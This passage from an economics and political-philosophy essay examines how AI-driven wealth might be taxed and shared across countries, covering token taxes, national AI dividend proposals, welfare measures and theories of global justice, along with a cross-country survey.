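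The cloud company that runs the model would check the AI company's figures and report the tax due. It would first compare the reported token count with its own records. If that failed, the tax authority would apply a standard charge based on typical use of similar models, as Norway taxes oil at an official price instead of the one a company reports. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the AI company's systems. *Position* concedes that the first two steps are unsolved research problems. For example, a company can count the same text as fewer tokens, or hide the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers.

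The tax would go to the user's country, which makes it attractive to countries without data centers. A Malawian's subscription would produce revenue for Malawi even if the model ran in Virginia. But the tax would be hard for Malawi to enforce, because its tax authority has no power over a cloud company in Virginia and would need that company's cooperation or American help. Malawi could more easily charge a higher rate of VAT on the subscription, which requires only the price on the bill and not a count of tokens.

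The revenue would also be modest. A million subscribers paying $20 a month spend $240 million a year, so a 10 percent tax would raise $24 million. Extending the tax to businesses would raise more, but people could avoid it by running an open-weight model on their own machines. *Position* suggests an international register of advanced chips to find them. The register might help find a bank with a large computer room, but it is unlikely to find a student running a small model on a laptop.

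Critics also say the tax would slow innovation and drive AI companies to countries with lower taxes. The second concern is weak, since a company that moved from California to Dubai would owe Malawi the same tax on its Malawian customers. The tax could still raise prices and exclude people who can barely afford AI. *Position* therefore proposes charging it only once AI is producing exceptional growth or profits.

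Governments could instead tax the computing operations that a model performs. This would be easier to audit, but the money would go to countries with data centers. *Position* adds that a tax on computation shrinks as models become more efficient, while a token tax on the same answer stays the same. That is true of a fixed charge per token, but *Position* proposes a percentage of the price, which would shrink whenever competition made tokens cheaper, as has been happening very fast.

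The United States could retaliate here too, so *Position* recommends that countries act in groups. A tax across the whole European Union would be harder to punish than one in Greece. African countries could try something similar. Their continental trade agreement already bans customs duties on digital products that originate in member countries, but it leaves them free to treat American or Chinese products differently.

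### When there are few wages left to tax

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask how a government should raise money as machines take over most work. They show that the most it can collect from taxes on labor, as a share of GDP, falls toward zero as capital's share of income approaches 100 percent. *Position* gives the formula as

(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε × (1 − α))

where α is capital's share and ε measures how much less people work when they keep less of their pay. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling is 46 percent of GDP when capital receives 40 percent of income, and 9.5 percent when capital receives 90 percent. To reach those ceilings, the government would have to take 77 percent of wages in the first case and 95 percent in the second.

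Korinek and Lockwood recommend consumption taxes. A constant 25 percent tax on everything people buy has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on all wages plus a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth. It therefore reaches rich owners of capital when they spend, without discouraging them from investing. Digital services taxes and token taxes fit this plan if they fall only on consumers. Taxing the AI that businesses use would discourage them from producing efficiently, so Korinek and Lockwood would mostly avoid it while people remain the main consumers.

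Their model has only one economy, however, and the argument is much weaker for Kenya than for the United States. An American who owns AI shares spends most of the dividends in America, where Kenya's VAT does not apply. If most Kenyans had no wages and few assets, they would be spending mainly what the government gave them, and taxing that spending would only take back part of those payments. Consumption taxes can therefore redistribute income that residents already receive, without bringing much new income into the country.

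In a more distant future, AI systems might use a growing share of output for their own purposes, and even consumption taxes would not reach that share. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the systems' capital directly, at about 4 percent a year in their simplest case. Only a government with power over the machines or their owners could collect this tax.

Poor countries can do more with tax bases that stay where they are. Korinek and Lockwood expect taxes on land and radio spectrum to become more valuable as labor taxes fade, because nobody can move these assets abroad or produce less of them in response. If cheaper goods leave people in Nairobi with more money for rent, a land tax would recover some of what their landlords gain. Korinek and Stiglitz add that digital payments can make informal earnings easier to tax. A taxi driver's cash fares are nearly invisible to a tax office, but a ride-hailing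 app records every trip. That would help until self-driving taxis replace the drivers. A land tax would last longer, though many poor countries have no complete record of who owns what, and large landowners often have allies in parliament who could oppose the tax.

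## Whose welfare the abundance scenarios count

Governments collect taxes mainly to spend on their own people. Most published plans for sharing AI's gains likewise give the money to the citizens of one country, though they often refer to "everyone" or "humanity".

### Who would receive the dividends

In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) predicts that AI will create "enough wealth for everyone to have what they need". The proposed American Equity Fund would collect 2.5 percent of the value of large companies and private land each year and pay the proceeds to US citizens over 18. Altman assumes that American companies and land will double in value to about $160 trillion within a decade, but that the tax will reduce this value by 15 percent. The fund would then receive about $3.4 trillion a year, or roughly $13,500 for each of 250 million adults. Divided among today's world population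 of 8.2 billion, the same money would be about $415 each, which would nearly double the income of a Malawian living on $500 a year.

Foreigners would help pay for this dividend. When a Brazilian subscribes to an American chatbot, the company becomes slightly more valuable, so the fund would receive slightly more, but none of that money would go to Brazil. Altman's earlier blog post, *American Equity*, similarly proposed giving every adult US citizen a yearly share of US GDP, partly to keep the country "in the global lead".

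OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposes a public wealth fund that would give "every citizen" a stake in AI-driven growth (quoted in Gardels, *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). The paper deals mostly with the United States but adds that solutions "must ultimately be global", according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*. It does not explain how a citizen of another country would get a stake. OpenAI calls its ideas "early and exploratory", so this may be an oversight rather than a decision.

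Senator Bernie Sanders argues that because AI rests on humanity's collective knowledge, "the wealth it generates must benefit humanity" (quoted in Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). But his June 2026 bill would pay only people in America. Companies with more than $200 million in yearly AI sales would hand over half their shares, which *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, values at $7 trillion. A 5 percent payout would give each American about $1,000 a year. The same money divided among everyone in the world would give each person $43 a year.

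The bill is unlikely to pass, and the fund could not sell its shares, so it would depend on dividends from companies that often make no profit. But public ownership has support well beyond Sanders. *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* (Munis, 2026) reports that Altman agreed the public should own part of the AI companies, though not half. President Trump has talked of giving pieces of them "to the American public", according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Even Americans might not receive the money, since the US government has no set use for the income from shares it already owns (Fortune, 2026).

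Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* is more explicit about the limits of its plan. It addresses its economic proposals to the US government because Anthropic is an American company, but describes the principles as "intended to be global." In an accompanying essay with the same title, Amodei suggests that taxes on "relevant companies" could pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor. That could work in the United States, but Malawi would have almost no relevant companies to tax even if it passed the same law.

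Politicians in other countries have also proposed sharing the gains nationally. Kim Yong-beom, policy chief to South Korea's president, proposed returning some of the extra tax revenue from the country's chip boom to "all citizens". The stock market fell by more than 5 percent in a day, and the president's office called the proposal a personal view, according to AsiaNews' *Govt policy chief calls for AI profit sharing*. The British member of parliament Byrne (2026) called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine*.

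Exceptions include Plan A, which provides payments to adults abroad, and the OpenAI Foundation, which intends to fund government capacity and public services "around the world", according to its *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*. More often, people in poor countries appear as users of AI rather than owners. Fortune (2025) reported that when Altman spoke in 2025 about what AI could do for the developing world, his example was a ChatGPT doctor for people whose alternative was "nothing at all".

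A government may have practical rather than selfish reasons for limiting a plan to its own citizens. The US government can tax American companies and already has a system for sending checks to Americans, but it has no register of people in Malawi. But if every government shared its own AI companies' profits only with its own citizens, most of the world's people would receive little or nothing.

### One economy with one household

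Many growth models contain a single economy with one typical household that does all the work and owns all the capital. This simplification is reasonable for estimating how fast output will grow, but economists who use it can leave people out without meaning to.

Treating everyone as one household also hides who gets the output. Suppose an economy's income is $100, of which $60 is wages and $40 is income from capital. Automation then doubles total income to $200 but cuts wages to $20. The model's single household loses $40 in wages and gains $140 from capital, so its income doubles. A person who lived entirely on wages would lose two-thirds of their income, but the model contains no such person. In effect, it assumes that the owners of the machines share their income with everyone else.

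That assumption is partly true within a rich country, where many workers have pensions and the state taxes the wealthy. It is much less true worldwide, because an American shareholder and a garment worker in Dhaka do not share a government that could tax one to support the other.

Coefficient Giving's model is better in this respect because it treats poorer countries as a separate group. But it assigns all 5.4 billion people in that group the average income of $4,200, so it doesn't distinguish between the owner of a Malian gold mine and a landless Malian family.

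### When world income rises and welfare falls

Even with separate figures for rich and poor countries, whether AI appears beneficial overall can depend on how one combines them. Suppose AI raises incomes by 5 percent for 1.2 billion people with $50,000 a year, and lowers them by 5 percent for 5.4 billion people with $4,200. The first group gains $3 trillion a year and the second loses $1.1 trillion, so world income rises by about $1.9 trillion.

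Coefficient Giving instead values a 1 percent rise in one person's income for one year at 500 of its own welfare dollars, whether the person is rich or poor. Since 1 percent of $50,000 is $500, a dollar counts as one welfare dollar for someone in the richer group and about 12 for someone with an income of $4,200.

| Measure | 1.2 billion richer people | 5.4 billion poorer people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
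| Income | +$3.0 trillion | −$1.1 trillion | +$1.9 trillion |
| Coefficient Giving's welfare dollars | +3.0 trillion | −13.5 trillion | −10.5 trillion |

This method is close to logarithmic welfare, in which doubling a person's income adds the same amount of welfare whether they start with $500 or $50,000. On an exactly logarithmic scale, the richer group's income would have to rise by about 26 percent to offset the poorer group's 5 percent loss. The richer group would need to gain only 1.9 percent to keep total world income unchanged.

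The richer group could fully compensate the poorer group and still be $1.9 trillion ahead. Some economists would therefore call the change an improvement, even if the compensation is never paid. Full compensation would cost more than five times what rich countries gave in aid in 2024. Without it, the poorer group would be worse off even though world income had risen.

The logarithmic measure has weaknesses too. It is a guess about how much money matters to people, and it breaks down for anyone with no income, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Applying it to average income also understates losses that fall on a few people. In a group with equal incomes, if one person in ten lost half their income and the rest lost nothing, average income would fall by 5 percent, but the loss of welfare would be about 35 percent larger than if everyone had lost 5 percent. Layoffs work roughly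 this way, since workers at a garment factory that closes lose all their wages while their neighbors keep theirs.

A group can fall behind without losing income in absolute terms. If incomes in the poorer group doubled to $8,400 while those in the richer group rose tenfold to $500,000, the poorer group would be much better off, but the ratio of richer to poorer incomes would rise from 12 to 60. A logarithmic measure counts this as a large gain for both groups. The very large welfare losses that Coefficient Giving estimates come from a scenario of this kind.

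Falling behind can still do harm. People who are 60 times as rich can outbid others for land, doctors and anything else in limited supply, and their governments can negotiate from a stronger position. Whether the gap would be unjust even without these effects is a question for moral philosophy.

### Duties to everyone equally

Peter Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) while refugees from what is now Bangladesh were starving. Singer argues that a person who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even though it will ruin their clothes. He also argues that distance makes no moral difference, so people who can prevent something very bad while sacrificing little ought to do so anywhere in the world.

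On Singer's view, the duty to help depends only on one person having money and another needing it, not on where the AI gains came from or whether AI caused anyone's poverty. The duty would be harder to refuse in a post-labor world, because an American whose income had risen tenfold would give up very little by helping a family in Mali. Critics object that the principle asks too much, since there is nearly always another child to save. Abundance weakens this objection by reducing the sacrifice that helping requires. Another problem is that Singer's argument gives the family a strong reason to hope for help but no claim to own a share of the machines.

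Charles Beitz comes closer to giving them one. His *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979) starts from John Rawls' theory of justice within one society. Rawls asks what rules people would choose if they did not know whether they would be rich or poor, and concludes that they would accept inequality only if it benefited the worst-off. Beitz applies the same test to the world. People who did not know which country they would be born in would be unlikely to agree to let each country keep whatever oil lay beneath it. And because trade and investment bind countries together, they would want the rule about the worst-off to apply worldwide.

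A fund for American citizens would fail this test unless it also benefited the poorest people in the world, since nobody earns being born in California. But unlike oil, AI models are something people have to build, so the argument about natural resources fits copper and cobalt better. The argument from trade has a more troubling weakness, because if machines replaced Bangladeshi workers, Bangladesh would have fewer economic ties with rich countries, and its people would lose part of their claim just when they needed it most. Beitz later stopped relying on existing ties and based the claim on what all people have in common as moral persons. That solves the problem, but it is less likely to persuade someone who thinks justice depends on a shared society.

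### Stronger duties to fellow citizens

Rawls himself rejected the worldwide version. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he argues that well-governed societies must help "burdened" ones until they can run decent institutions, after which the duty ends. He imagines two societies that start equally rich. One saves and industrializes, while the other prefers a slower, pastoral life. Some decades later, the first is twice as rich. Rawls thinks it would be wrong to tax the first to compensate the second for its own choice.

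For AI, this would mean helping Mali build a working tax office, courts and schools, but not paying Malians a dividend forever. The OpenAI Foundation's plan to support public institutions abroad fits this view quite well. Rawls' example is less convincing for frontier AI because Mali did not choose a quiet life over building it. Rawls also thought that a country's political culture mattered more to its wealth than its resources did. That was plausible when a well-run country could grow by exporting the products of its labor, as South Korea did. If full automation made such growth impossible, a country could have excellent institutions and still be very poor.

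Thomas Nagel gives another reason to treat fellow citizens differently. In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), he argues that a state makes laws in its citizens' name and forces them to obey, so it owes them a justification for the inequalities those laws produce. In his view, people in different countries do not owe one another the same kind of equality because there is no world state, but they do have a humanitarian duty to relieve extreme hardship.

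Americans could therefore demand a fair share of AI profits from one another, while Malawians could demand only relief from severe poverty. But powerful states also impose rules on foreigners who have no vote. The United States can decide which countries may buy advanced chips, and it has threatened tariffs against countries that tax American technology companies. If coercion creates duties of justice, those duties probably don't stop completely at the border.

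David Miller puts more weight on nationality than on law. In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), he argues that nations are communities whose members have special obligations to one another, and that a nation should generally live with the results of its decisions. He holds that everyone is entitled to a minimum that covers their basic needs, but not to an equal share. His view would permit a large American dividend as long as people elsewhere reached that minimum. His argument is weakest where people had little control over their nation's decisions. A garment worker in Dhaka did not choose her country's dependence on clothing exports, and its leaders in the 1980s could not have known that robots might one day do the sewing.

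These philosophers disagree much less about the world today than about a rich world in which nobody is desperate. Even views that favor fellow citizens would require rich countries to prevent extreme poverty if they could do it cheaply. Giving a dollar a day to each of the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty would cost about $256 billion a year, or less than a quarter of 1 percent of world output. None of the national dividend plans would provide that money.

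### An inheritance from all of humanity

Yelizarova argues for a global dividend on the basis of shared knowledge. This makes the dividend an inheritance rather than a gift, so the argument doesn't depend on what the rich owe the poor. The summary of Sanders' bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, quotes Altman as acknowledging that models learned from the "collective experience, knowledge" of humanity. But Sanders limits the benefits to the US, which is hard to defend, since the models also learned from the work of Indian mathematicians and Nigerian novelists.

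Kim's argument is more consistent. He attributes South Korea's chip profits to an industrial base that "the entire nation" built over half a century, so it makes some sense to pay the nation. But Korean chipmakers also relied on physics from Europe and machines from the Netherlands. Tracing the contributions further back would extend the claim to more countries, and there is no obvious place to stop.

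The argument may also apply too broadly. Steam engines and vaccines drew on shared knowledge too, and few people think every vaccine maker owes everyone in the world a share of its profits. An AI company can reply that the knowledge is still available to everyone, and that the company created the extra value by spending billions on chips and researchers. Shared knowledge is probably a good reason why the companies should not keep everything, but it does not determine whether the public's share should be 5 percent or 50.

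### What people in 64 countries want

The argument seems to be popular, at least among people who answer online surveys. The Collective Intelligence Project, which studies how to involve the public in decisions about AI, worked with the Windfall Trust to survey 1,041 people in 64 countries. The project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports that 46 percent thought AI's benefits should be shared because AI is built on shared human knowledge. Another 32 percent saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs, and 13 percent as payment for the use of people's data. Compensation for lost jobs narrowly led in Europe and clearly led in the Middle East and North Africa.

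Respondents were asked to choose between two societies in which AI does most tasks. 52 percent preferred the one with guaranteed jobs, and 39 percent the one with guaranteed income. Those who preferred jobs often mentioned purpose and social connection. This is a problem for abundance scenarios that measure success by income, because a generous dividend would not replace everything people now get from work. But only about 27 percent said their current job met their own standard for a good one.

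People also wanted different things from their own community and from a global fund. Asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57 percent chose free public services and 10 percent chose cash. But 67 percent wanted a global fund to send cash straight to people, while 9 percent preferred grants to governments or better public services. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but do not trust governments to deliver them, which fits the finding that 56 percent distrusted their government. The 67 percent figure measures how people would want a fund to pay, not how many support having one.

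Respondents' views on who should come first were closer to Singer's than to the national plans. About 64 percent would start with the poorest regions, even if AI had not caused their poverty. The fund was hypothetical, though, and saying this is easier than voting for a tax to pay for a real one.

The sample is also far from representative of the world's population. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Two-thirds were under 35, most were urban and comfortable online, and nearly all came across AI at least once a week. With an average of 16 people per country, the survey cannot show what Kenyans or Indonesians as a whole think, and the researchers do not claim that it can. It entirely missed people without reliable internet access, including many of the people a global dividend would be meant to help first.

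### People missing from the records

Being left out of data could cause poverty as well as problems for surveys. Lechuga López and Lara (2026) argue in *The Invisibility Hypothesis* that as AI systems take over decisions about credit, insurance, supply chains and public programs, they will favor people whose identity, transactions and work they can check. Many informal workers and small producers in poor countries would be "economically invisible" to such systems.

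A vegetable seller in Bamako who deals in cash has no sales records. If an AI system decides who gets a bank loan, it may turn her down because it cannot estimate the risk. Without a loan, she cannot build up a repayment history, so the system will probably turn her down again. She could lose opportunities like this long before a robot could run her stall. Lechuga López and Lara fear a long-run change "from exploitation to exclusion". Colonial powers treated people brutally but needed their labor, whereas an automated economy might require only their land and minerals.

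The most likely outcome, according to the paper, is a milder one in which informal economies survive but lose their connection to the systems that allocate money. The paper's argument is theoretical and does not test the hypothesis. Some evidence from Kenya counts against it, where lenders have used mobile-phone and M-Pesa records for over a decade to offer small loans to people whom banks had ignored. AI could extend this lending by interpreting scattered records. But borrowers must first have some digital record, and the loans have often been expensive.

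Exclusion would affect some people in a poor country more than others. Lechuga López and Lara expect elites with capital and foreign connections to remain part of the AI economy while the poorest people drop out of it. Average income could then rise without most people gaining anything. If the richest 1 percent of a country's people receive 15 percent of its income, and AI raises national income by 10 percent, all of which goes to them, their incomes rise by two-thirds and everyone else's stay the same. When welfare is measured by the logarithm of each person's income, the country's average welfare rises only about a twentieth as much as it would if everyone's income had grown by 10 percent.

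The same thing could happen to money from a global fund. A dividend paid to a government would tempt its rulers as much as the mineral rents that The Argument warns about. For Singer and Beitz, who count individual people, a payment that a minister kept would have failed. Someone who thinks mainly of duties between nations might consider the obligation met, though Rawls would not if the country's institutions were no better afterward. Paying people directly would bypass the minister, but the landless family in Mali probably has few official records and little influence over its government, so it could miss out either way.
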